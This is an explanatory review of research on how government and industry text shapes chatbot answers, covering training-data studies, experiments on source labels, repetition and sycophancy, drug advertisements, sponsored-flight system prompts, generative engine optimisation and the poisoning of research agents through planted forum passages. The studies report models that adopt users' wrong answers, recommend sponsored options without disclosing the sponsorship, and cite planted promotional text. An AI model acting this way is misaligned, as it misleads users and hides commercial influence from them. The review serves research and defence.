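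Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies could prove the case alone, since the training of commercial models is secret. They argue that the studies are convincing together. The Llama experiment supports this argument because they knew exactly what text they had added. They do not claim that AI companies wanted to please Beijing.

The results have also held up on newer models. The project's *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Chinese leaders and institutions. This rerun left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. The original study had included them, and a refusal usually lost to a real answer.

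Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss favourability that is present in both. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was asked about China, its Chinese answer was judged more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. The researchers' *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compared models with one another in the same language. It combined the pairwise judgments into a single scale, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

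### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. A government with power over the national media in such a country probably also has power over much of the text in that language. The researchers asked roughly 135 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

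Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one in 75% of comparisons for countries in the worst category of the press freedom index, and in 54% for countries in the best. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages differed little, and occasionally the English ones were slightly more favourable, so using a country's own language does not by itself make answers more favourable to its government. For newer models, Messing reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries.

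That is a very strong correlation, but countries without a free press differ from countries with one in many other ways. Some have small languages with little text online, so a model may learn them poorly and write vaguer answers, which a judge could mistake for approval. The researchers describe this result as correlational and use the work on China to explain it.

### From a government to an industry

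A government can influence what models learn by publishing text and by stopping others from publishing theirs. The comparisons between languages capture both effects. A company can sue a critic or withdraw its advertising, but it cannot prevent health agencies, universities and newspapers from writing about gambling or tobacco. The gaps that Waight and colleagues found for China are therefore a poor guide to the size of any industry effect. The Llama experiment is more relevant because it isolates the effect of adding text, although the model was answering in a language where official text had little competition.

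State-coordinated text made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall but almost a quarter of those on party plenums. No industry dominates a whole language as the Chinese state does, but one might similarly dominate a narrow topic such as taxes on heated tobacco. Such a topic would be a data void, with few reliable pages. The relevant number is the share of pages an industry produced on a particular question, which nobody appears to have measured.

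State text spreads much as press releases do. Newspapers and websites reprinted official wording until most copies were outside official sites, and news sites reprint press releases in a similar way. Blueprint for Free Speech notes that state outlets also rarely charge readers, which makes their articles easy to crawl. Company websites are free too, while much independent journalism is behind paywalls. This advantage is smaller for an industry with active opponents, because health agencies and charities also publish for free.

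The researchers found no evidence that governments had written any of this material with chatbots in mind. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (Pierson and Wang) describes how China now also releases training datasets deliberately, but the text in these studies apparently reached the models as a side effect of ordinary media control. If that is right, an industry could influence chatbots without planning to, by publishing enough text for other purposes.

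Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's public affairs school that "large language models separate the message from the messenger" (Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026)). This is source loss, the part of the argument that applies most directly to companies. But the comparisons measured how favourable an answer was, not whether it named its sources, so an answer that attributed a flattering claim to the *People's Daily* could have won as easily as one that presented the claim as fact.

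Favourability is also a poor measure of industry framing. The judges chose which answer reflected more positively on a leader, a country or an institution. A chatbot could harshly criticise tobacco companies and still tell users that a sales ban is unworkable, which is the message the companies care about.

### Repeating the studies for an industry

The search of training data would be the easiest study to repeat. Researchers could collect consultation responses, press releases and trade association reports on gambling or tobacco, and look for matching passages in an open English dataset such as Dolma 3. They would need to check a sample by hand, because a news story that quotes an industry claim to rebut it would also match. Matching five-word sequences would miss thoroughly reworded claims. Running the same search with campaigners' reports would show which side's text is more common.

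The memorisation test would work on commercial models using phrases from widely reprinted press releases. It would probably find less memorised text than it did for China, since few companies repeat a sentence as often as a government repeats a slogan. A low score would not rule out influence from reworded text.

The most informative study would repeat the Llama experiment with tobacco industry documents. It would need far more text than the 43 submissions on the UK tobacco ban, so researchers might have to combine many years of documents from several countries. Since even general Chinese text shifted Llama's answers, they would also need to compare the results with those from training on tobacco policy texts by people with no stake in the market. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of training on any text about tobacco policy for the effect of lobbying.

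The comparison between Chinese and English has no good commercial equivalent, because a casino group and its critics usually publish in the same language. Researchers could compare models trained before and after a large campaign, but successive models differ in many other ways. They could also borrow the fifth study's method of taking real questions from WildChat, choosing ones about vaping or cryptocurrency. This would at least show how chatbots respond to the wording people use.

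Researchers could adapt the 37-country audit by replacing press freedom with a measure of an industry's importance, such as gambling's share of tax revenue, and asking models about gambling law in each national language. If answers were more favourable to the industry where it was larger, the industry's publications would be one explanation. But countries with large gambling industries often have more permissive laws and a public that is used to betting, and a model could learn to give favourable answers from either.

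## Experiments on repeated, attributed and sponsored text in the prompt

Putting text into a model's prompt takes much less compute than training on it. It also gives researchers finer control, because they can change one label or repeat one paragraph, keep everything else the same, and measure how the answer changes. The setup also resembles retrieval, where a chatbot may receive pages that disagree.

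Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a tobacco sales ban, and it retrieves one page from a health ministry and three from cigarette companies that warn about a black market. The answer might depend on who published the pages or on how often the warning appears. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on subjects unrelated to regulation.

### Who the source is

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements. Each pair consists of two small tables about an invented person, building, product or other entity, and the tables disagree on one detail, such as a person's nationality. Neither table is correct, so no model could have learned the right answer in pretraining. The researchers also invented the sources, which were government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals with common American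 names, and social media accounts with random usernames.

The researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of the two answers. They did this once with unlabelled tables and once with a source named for each table. Their measure of source preference (SP) is the difference:

> SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources)

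P(A) is the probability of answer A, scaled so that P(A) and P(B) add up to 100%. Subtracting the second term removes any lean towards A that the model already had, perhaps because one value looks more likely. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because many models tend to pick the first table or the last.

In an example with invented numbers, one table says a fictional bridge opened in 1962, and the other says 1971. When neither table names a source, a model assigns 1962 a probability of 48%. This rises to 60% when the researchers attribute 1962 to a government agency and 1971 to a social media user. SP is 0.60 − 0.48 = +0.12, a preference of 12 percentage points for the government agency. A negative value would mean that the social media user had more influence.

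All 13 models favoured a statement with a named source over one marked as having no source. When both statements had sources, the models overall favoured government most, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers had more influence. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The order stayed the same for 11 models when the researchers let them answer that the question could not be settled. Most models rarely chose that option, although it was the correct one.

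The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The replies usually matched the models' behaviour but contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons. Testing a chatbot is therefore a better way to learn which sources it relies on than asking it.

None of the invented sources was a company or a trade association, so the study doesn't show where an industry source would rank. A model might give a tobacco company less weight because it is an interested party, or give a trade body more weight because its name includes "Institute" or "Council". Industry text can also appear under a government's name, as with the tobacco importers' letter on GOV.UK. If a retrieval system labels pages by domain, that letter could gain some of the weight that models give to official sources. Schuster and colleagues warn that companies can lobby and capture institutions, and they don't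 recommend their ranking as one models should follow.

### Repetition against credibility

Repetition could overturn the models' ranking of sources. When the prompt contained one government table and two copies of a conflicting table from social media, all 13 models favoured the social media version.

There could be a good reason for this, since agreement between independent reports is evidence. To separate the effect of a true majority from that of repetition, the researchers compared three versions of the prompt, each with a single government table on the opposing side.

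| Social media side of the prompt | Average change in SP |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| The same table from two users, shown once for each | 33.9 points |
| One table credited to two users, shown once | 6.2 points |

In the bridge example, a 30-point change would lower the probability of 1962 from 60% to 30%, and SP from +12 to −18. In the last row of the table, two users agreed, as in the row above, but the text appeared only once, and the models still favoured the government. Almost all of the effect came from the extra copies of the text rather than the extra source.

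In most models, a repeated table with no source also outweighed a single table with a named source. This is a problem for any retrieval system that collects several reprints of one press release. Removing exact duplicates would have solved it in this experiment but, as in pretraining, would miss reworded copies. Some repetition should also count, as when two statistics agencies arrive at the same figure independently.

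The researchers next told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition affect the answer. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. They then tried fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They kept one frozen copy as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student". The teacher received a prompt with each table shown once, while the student received the same prompt both as it was and with one table duplicated. Training minimised this quantity:

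> Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger term pushes the student to answer as if the duplicate were absent. The smaller term preserves the teacher's source preferences in the student.

Training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts. When the prompt also included an instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repeating an unattributed table against a government one fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. When the competing table came from social media, the repetition effect fell by 78.3% and the preference for the government source grew slightly.

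Developers could therefore train at least one small model to pay less attention to copies, but the researchers do not know whether the method works with ordinary prose or other kinds of conflict. The training also preserves the model's existing source preferences, so a model that gives an industry institute too much weight would do so more consistently.

### Illusory truth in four models

People tend to rate a claim as more true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether language models show a similar effect. They had each model play a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated claim and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance,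 interest or sentiment. The last three ratings help distinguish an effect on perceived truth from a general tendency to rate familiar claims higher.

Repetition affected the four models differently. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated claims 0.98 points higher for truth, and its other ratings rose by less, so it showed a genuine illusory truth effect. Qwen 2.5 7B's truth ratings rose by 1.01 points, but its importance ratings rose by 1.18, which looks like a general effect of exposure. Llama 3.1 8B's truth ratings rose by only 0.10, while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, showed no detectable effect on truth and rated repeated claims as slightly less interesting.

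Gemma, Qwen and Llama were also among Schuster and colleagues' 13 models, all of which favoured a repeated table. Llama's tiny gain here suggests that the effect of repetition depends on the task as well as the model. Here the models rated a claim from 1 to 7, whereas any small advantage can decide a choice between two conflicting tables. The other posts in the feed also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation, roughly as much as differences between the claims.

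Bouleimen and colleagues compared claims that a model had processed five times with claims it had never processed, so one appearance might have been enough to produce the whole effect. The GPT-5-nano result still shows that a source-frequency effect within the prompt is not inevitable, even in a small model, but one model is not enough to establish whether larger or newer ones generally resist repetition.

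### A credible label against the user's opinion

Models have no prior knowledge of invented facts to weigh against the prompt. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, instead tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied whom they attributed it to.

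Models often switch to a user's mistaken view, a tendency called sycophancy. But they switched far more often when a view came from an expert, a reference work or several agreeing sources than when it came from the user. A neutral third party had less influence than the user. The models also switched more often when the prompt said the source had been more accurate in the past. When the user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

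Results from a lookup tool had an especially strong effect, which matters for retrieval because web search results also reach the model as tool output. Most models shifted their answers almost as much when a user merely reported the tool's result, so the description of the evidence seems to have mattered more than whether it came directly from the tool.

The labels in this experiment were only words in the prompt, and the claims beneath them were false. A company could benefit from the same tendency without deceiving anyone about the facts. It could fund a report, have an institute publish it, and let a retrieval system label the report with the institute's name. This is an extrapolation, because the sources in the experiment had no declared commercial interest and the questions had correct answers.

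The two Claude models differed greatly in how often they adopted a suggested answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5. This comparison also included questions the models had first got wrong, paired with a claim supporting the right answer. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it was also less likely to accept a well-supported correction.

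Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added instructions against sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet the models also became less responsive to credible sources. A developer who made a chatbot more resistant to industry pages could likewise make it slower to accept that a law has changed or that new research has overturned an old estimate.

### A drug advertisement beside a clinical case

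Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested real drug advertisements in a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that they gave 33 clinical cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case appeared either alone or immediately after a clearly labeled advertisement, with the patient and treatment options unchanged.

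In the main experiment of *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), models had to choose one of four drugs, with or without an advertisement for one of them in the prompt. The advertisement described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The whole study covered 258,559 responses. Because the advertisement gave no instructions, the test is closer to a company's page turning up in a search than to a chatbot's operator instructing it to promote a product.

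The average hides large differences between developers:

| Models (versions from February 2026) | Increase in choice of the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | More than 20 points each |
| OpenAI models | 3 to 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No clear effect |

The share went from 0% to 100% in four combinations of model and drug, two of which involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure. But the results for the three most advanced Claude models show that an advertisement in the prompt need not influence the choice at all. The study cannot establish why results differ between developers, because their models differ in training data, size and post-training, any of which could be responsible.

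The advertisements mostly shifted choices among clinically appropriate treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence hard to detect, because a doctor who checked the answer against the guidelines would find nothing wrong.

Some of the models also had to explain their choice in their own words. Only 29.9% of these responses mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. This gap is partly to be expected, since advertisements list a drug's benefits and those benefits are natural reasons for choosing it. The low rate of acknowledgement is stronger evidence of source loss, because the advertisement was labelled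 in the prompt and most responses still didn't mention it.

An advertisement also puts a drug's name in the prompt, and that alone might make a model more likely to recommend it, so a neutral encyclopaedia entry in the same position could have had some of the same effect. Familiarity seems to matter even without added text. Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that five models favoured well-known brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The Lancet experiment also used one advertisement and one question at a time, and a chatbot that retrieves pages from several rival companies might be harder to push in any one direction. The researchers did not study whether the changed recommendations affected what doctors prescribed.

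### Sponsored flights

In other experiments, the commercial influence is an instruction to the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, where a chatbot's operator sets out how it should behave, encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

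Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed wealthy (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). Two rewordings of the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference.

A second test is more relevant to framing because the models' slant, like that of industry framing, came from emphasis and omission. The user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and how it described the two. They found no false statements about either flight, but some models presented the sponsored one more favourably. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the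 sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. It would therefore have scored very well on a test that measured only promotional language.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They also tried adding a short request to the user's message, never longer than 30 tokens. These are the rates at which the models then recommended the expensive sponsored flight:

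| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

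The request for a table worked best, but the paper's title overstates the table's role. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction without a table worked almost as well in the open-weight models. Most of the improvement may have come from giving the model a clear rule that the sponsored flight could not satisfy. Testing a table without the rule would show how much the format contributes.

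Maier and colleagues also instructed the models to promote three payday lenders, which offer short-term, high-cost loans, and then had them answer someone in financial distress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned a lender or this type of loan in all 200 responses, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search that could also pick up warnings against the lenders, although a manual check of 30 replies suggested that such errors were rare. The researchers did not test their counter-prompts here. They argue that a person in distress is unlikely to compare products, so protection would have to come from the model's safety training.

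Their replication also shows how much these percentages depend on the scoring method. When GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and an open-weight model each judged the same replies from the ten open-weight models, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 71% or 65%, depending on the judge. In an early version of the replication, the judge also read the models' hidden reasoning and, because the word "sponsor" appeared there, wrongly counted the user as having been told of the sponsorship. But the request for a table left a rate of only 1.0% to 1.9% whichever model judged the replies, so the evidence that the request works is much more secure than the estimate of the starting rate.

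### From flights and drugs to regulation

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of commercial influence on AI answers, cites work from outside medicine as evidence that such influence is possible, but not as a guide to how large it would be in health. In one of the cited studies, models writing software replaced a service the user had specified with another provider's. The same approach makes sense for regulation, since a 13-point rise in choosing an advertised drug can't be used to estimate how far a casino group's report would shift an answer about stake limits.

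A chatbot answering a policy question can present several positions, but most of these experiments forced a single choice, where a small change in probability can produce a different answer. In a longer reply, the same influence might only move the black-market argument from the fourth paragraph to the first, or give it two more sentences than the evidence on smoking deaths. To measure that, researchers would need to score emphasis and attribution, as Wu and colleagues did for flights.

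Models have also learned a great deal about tobacco and gambling in pretraining, unlike the invented entities in Schuster and colleagues' tables. This prior knowledge should limit the influence of a single retrieved page, but Shapira and colleagues' results suggest some influence remains, since their models abandoned answers they had already got right. The experiments with invented facts may be a closer match for a likely data void such as heated tobacco taxes.

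The drug study may be the best available analogy, because the advertisements worked mainly where several answers were defensible, which is true by definition of contested regulatory questions. If the pattern carried over, industry text would be more likely to shift a chatbot from a generational sales ban towards a minimum age of 21 than to make it deny that smoking causes cancer. This remains a guess until someone tests it with policy documents. A simple test would present the same submission under the name of a tobacco company, a think tank or a health agency, and check whether the name changes how much weight the models give its argument.

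The counter-prompt is harder to adapt to regulatory questions. Travellers can tell a chatbot to pick the cheapest flight, but people who disagree about a tobacco ban usually disagree about which effects should count. A table comparing policies would favour one side or the other depending on whether it covered business costs and illicit trade or deaths and addiction. A user could instead ask the chatbot to list the main arguments, who makes each one and what they stand to gain. This would address source loss directly, but only if the retrieved pages disclosed those interests or the model had learned about them elsewhere.

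## Experiments on rewriting web pages so that chatbots use them

In the experiments with drug advertisements and conflicting tables, researchers put the text into the model's prompt themselves. A company's web page has to pass through a search system first, and most pages a search engine finds never reach the model. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is an attempt to improve a page's chances of reaching it. GEO grew out of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of writing and arranging pages so that search engines rank them higher.

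### From a question to a citation

A chatbot that searches the web usually works in four steps. A model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a long list of candidate pages. A second program, the reranker, compares each candidate with the query more carefully and keeps a few. The language model then receives those texts and writes an answer that may cite only some of them.

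Suppose a trade body wants its report on heated tobacco taxes to appear in the answer. It has different options at each step:

| Step | What the trade body can influence |
|---|---|
| Search queries | Very little, except by popularising the terms people use in their questions |
| Retrieval | The standing of its website, the page's title, description and headings, and whether the wording matches common queries |
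| Reranking | How directly the page answers the question, and how early |
| Writing the answer | How clear, specific and well supported the main text is |

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 GEO studies and distinguished several kinds of success. A chatbot may retrieve a page, use it, cite it or feature it prominently, and the user may then open it. A page can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. Results also vary with the chatbot, the date, the user's location and the wording of the question, and by chance.

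### The first benchmark

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice and ran the first large test of it in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions in 25 subject areas and saved the top five Google results for each. GPT-3.5 then answered 1,000 of the questions from those pages. For each of these, the researchers picked one page at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and measured how much more prominent it became in the answer.

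Their main measure of visibility is based on the number of words in the sentences that cite a page, with more weight on earlier sentences:

> Visibility = Σ (words in *s* × e^(−position of *s* / *N*)) ÷ total words in the answer

The sum covers every sentence *s* that cites the page, and *N* is the number of sentences in the answer. When a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. The researchers then rescale the scores so that they add up to 100%. Suppose an answer has five equally long sentences, each citing a different page. Every page accounts for 20% of the words, but after weighting, the page cited in the first sentence scores about 29% and the page cited in the last about 13%.

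Before rewriting, the chosen pages had an average visibility of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, and citing sources to 24.6%. Making the prose smoother helped about as much as citing sources. A more authoritative tone made no significant difference, and repeating search terms, an old search engine optimization technique, lowered visibility to 17.7%. Adding statistics worked best on questions about law and government, followed by debates and matters of opinion, the categories closest to contested regulatory questions.

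The study's largest average gain, 115.1%, comes from a separate test in which Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, the page that Google ranked fifth gained this much visibility, while the top page lost 30.3%. The pages' shares of visibility add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. The researchers welcome the result as a help to small websites. In a dispute over gambling law, the same effect could help a little-known charity overtake a higher-ranked casino group, or a casino group overtake a higher-ranked health ministry.

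Some of the added evidence may also be invented. In one of the study's examples, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about work. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later used the statistics method on descriptions of 80 fictional products. An automated checker flagged all 80 for numbers that the product specifications did not support.

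### Learning what a chatbot tends to cite

Aggarwal and colleagues chose their nine methods by hand. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, a system that generates rewriting rules automatically. For each of thousands of questions, it takes the two retrieved pages that differ most in visibility and has a language model explain the difference. Further prompts condense these explanations into short rules, merge similar ones and drop any that look spurious. A rewriting model then receives the rules as instructions. Typical rules are to cover every key aspect of a topic and to explain causes.

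On research questions answered by Gemini, AutoGEO raised the chosen page's visibility from 20% to 44%, compared with 28% for the best earlier method. A small model trained to follow the rules reached 39% for less than 1% of the cost. Across three sets of questions, the two versions averaged 36% more visibility than the best earlier method.

The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%, so a publisher could probably write one version of a page for all three. The rules for shopping questions overlapped much less with the rules for general questions.

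The researchers call their approach cooperative because the answers stayed about as good as before. This was mostly true for Gemini, but with Claude, one measure of how faithfully the answers reflected their sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on the research questions, though it rose on the shopping questions.

AutoGEO's tests also started with five pages already in the prompt. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed set of pages in this way as the standard method for comparing GEO methods. Newer systems, such as the one in *AgenticGEO* (Yuan and Sun, 2026), are designed to avoid rules that fit one chatbot too closely, but even a page that suits the model perfectly has no effect if the search engine doesn't find it.

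### When the search engine has to find the page

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested GEO with a complete search system covering 171,003 web pages. The first stage ranked pages by how well their words matched the query, a reranker kept the top ten, and GPT-5-mini wrote the answer. For each of 2,700 questions, they chose a page that had already reached the model, rewrote it, returned it to the collection and ran the search again. They tried AutoGEO, eight of Aggarwal and colleagues' methods, and a combination of those eight.

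| What they rewrote | In the top 20 search results | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Main text, AutoGEO alone | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Titles, descriptions, headings and markup, average of ten methods | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both, average of ten methods | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Both, with a method designed for every step | 75% | 80% | 58% |

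On average, rewriting the main text made a page less likely to appear in the answer. Even adding statistics, which had worked well in the first benchmark, lowered the citation rate from 50% to 48%. AutoGEO did worst because it made pages much longer and made their wording less like what people search for. Better titles and descriptions helped the search engine find a page, but the model took most of its citations from the main text. For shopping questions, every method lowered the citation rate, perhaps because product pages already suit their readers.

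The test is somewhat biased against GEO. Every chosen page started in the top ten after reranking, so the share of pages there could only fall, and even a harmless change would have pushed some out. The losses also depend on the search method. When the search compared meaning instead of matching words, the average loss at the first stage shrank from 9% to 2%, and AutoGEO's from 36% to 2%. When it combined both methods, the average loss was 5% and AutoGEO's was 7%.

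Kim and colleagues' own method, which takes each step into account, raised the citation rate by eight percentage points. That is useful for a publisher but well short of the doubling AutoGEO achieved when its pages were certain to reach the model.

Kong and colleagues moved the test to the live web. For each of 80 fictional brands, they published six products with the same specifications and almost the same price. One kept its original description, and the other five had descriptions rewritten by different GEO methods. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the web addresses and asked for a ranking. The product rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a page in response to its rankings, came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

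Any two of these chatbots agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of brands. CORE's success rate with ChatGPT ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the order of the links. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the descriptions directly, usually ranked CORE's product last or nearly last and most often chose the original. CORE may have succeeded partly because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve its pages. They also supplied the pages' addresses, so no search engine had to find them.

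### Questions with few competing pages

Most GEO experiments involve questions that many pages already answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, instead studied data voids, which are subjects with almost no coverage. They made up claims on 56 such subjects, published a single page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or address appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Of the answers that used or cited a page, 73.2% gave no warning about it. Sceptical questions made a warning more likely but had little effect on whether the content appeared.

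The choice of website made the biggest difference to whether a page appeared in chatbots' answers. Pages on a long-established site appeared in 56% of answers, while pages on the most obscure sites never appeared. GEO features such as statistics and summaries had no detectable effect. Only 10 of the 56 pages lacked these features, so the study could rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

Trade associations usually have established websites, the condition that mattered most, but so do health agencies and universities. A narrow regulatory question, such as how to tax heated tobacco, is a milder void than those Guerra and colleagues tested, because some independent pages exist and the terms are in general use. They invented their claims, and their questions repeated the distinctive terms or premises on their pages.

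A popular subject can have a similar weakness if a chatbot keeps returning to the same few pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a long report, using 176 questions on 11 topics, including investments, medicine and restaurants. Three open systems retrieved between 17% and 23% of their pages from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and a few of these pages came up repeatedly.

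The researchers then simulated adding a short promotional passage to one such page, without changing the live page. The agents cited the altered page in 38% to 51% of their reports. In a separate test on health supplements, up to about 10% of the reports recommended a fake compound. Blocking all public posts stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and automated checks did not reliably find the planted text. The passages promoted products and services, so the experiment cannot show whether a comment about vape flavour bans would influence a report on the law.

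### A citation is not a change of position

GEO studies mostly count citations, mentions and rankings. By these measures, the answer "Imperial Brands calls the ban unenforceable, but the government's evidence suggests otherwise" would count as a success for Imperial. An answer that repeated the black-market argument without naming anyone would serve the company better but score zero.

*VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) is the closest GEO experiment to a policy question. It uses questions and archived web pages from the 2024 US presidential election and Japan's 2026 general election. Zhang and Xiao rewrote one page in each set of pages to promote a party, then had three models answer from that set without web search. Reorganising the page raised the share of answers that mentioned the party by 0.8 percentage points for the US Democrats, whom most answers already mentioned, and by 2.6 to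 4.3 points for Japanese parties.

Rewrites that sharpened the argument, for instance by raising and rebutting objections, also helped. Both approaches worked better than adding quotations, statistics or references, so Aggarwal and colleagues' results may not apply to politics. With GPT-4o-mini, presenting the user as a Democrat instead of a Republican changed the Democrats' share of the answer by 11.6 points, about five times as much as rewriting a page. But Zhang and Xiao counted favourable and unfavourable mentions alike, so criticism could increase a party's visibility.

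*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) directly measured models' positions on 107 public debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, using human-written arguments for each side. Nine models had to choose a side, first without any arguments and then with different mixtures of them. When Llama 3.1 405B received only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When a single argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single opposing argument shifted their answers by more than 50%.

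On other issues the arguments had no effect, and a few shifts went against the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more supportive of a TikTok ban after receiving only arguments against it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side on subjects such as gun control, but it stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. The arguments came from an edited reference site, and nobody had written them to influence a model. All the models are now old, and the forced choice may again exaggerate the shifts. However, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and Google's AI Overviews sometimes took sides on debate questions without being forced to.

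There is therefore separate evidence that rewriting can help a page reach the model and that arguments that reach the model can change its position. No GEO experiment seems to have tested both steps together by rewriting an ordinary policy page, sending it through a full search and measuring the chatbot's stance on the policy. The closest work is on deliberate attacks. Topic-FlipRAG manipulates opinions on the same kind of debates through retrieved documents, but Triedman and Shmatikov object that its questions were not neutral.

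### Who can supply the evidence, and what a filter can catch

Guerra and colleagues compared relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved with relevant pages that it missed. The retrieved pages more often contained accurate technical terms, statistics and references, as did the pages it cited. Pages with an authoritative tone or fluent prose tended to be cited less often, and the result for fluent prose conflicts with what Aggarwal and colleagues found. These are only correlations, drawn from obscure factual questions, and Kim and colleagues found that replacing ordinary words with technical ones hurt retrieval. Still, concrete factual content seems to matter more than confident or promotional wording.

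A well-funded trade body can easily provide that content, and can do so without making any false statements. It can commission surveys, pay consultants to estimate the size of the black market, and employ people to turn the results into clear pages that answer every likely question.

Independent researchers, regulators and charities have the same kind of material as industry, such as the UK government's assessment of the tobacco ban and ASH's survey of retailers. Clear titles and early answers take little effort, so GEO does not inherently favor industry. The advantage probably goes to whoever has the staff and motivation to keep doing it, but these experiments did not measure that.

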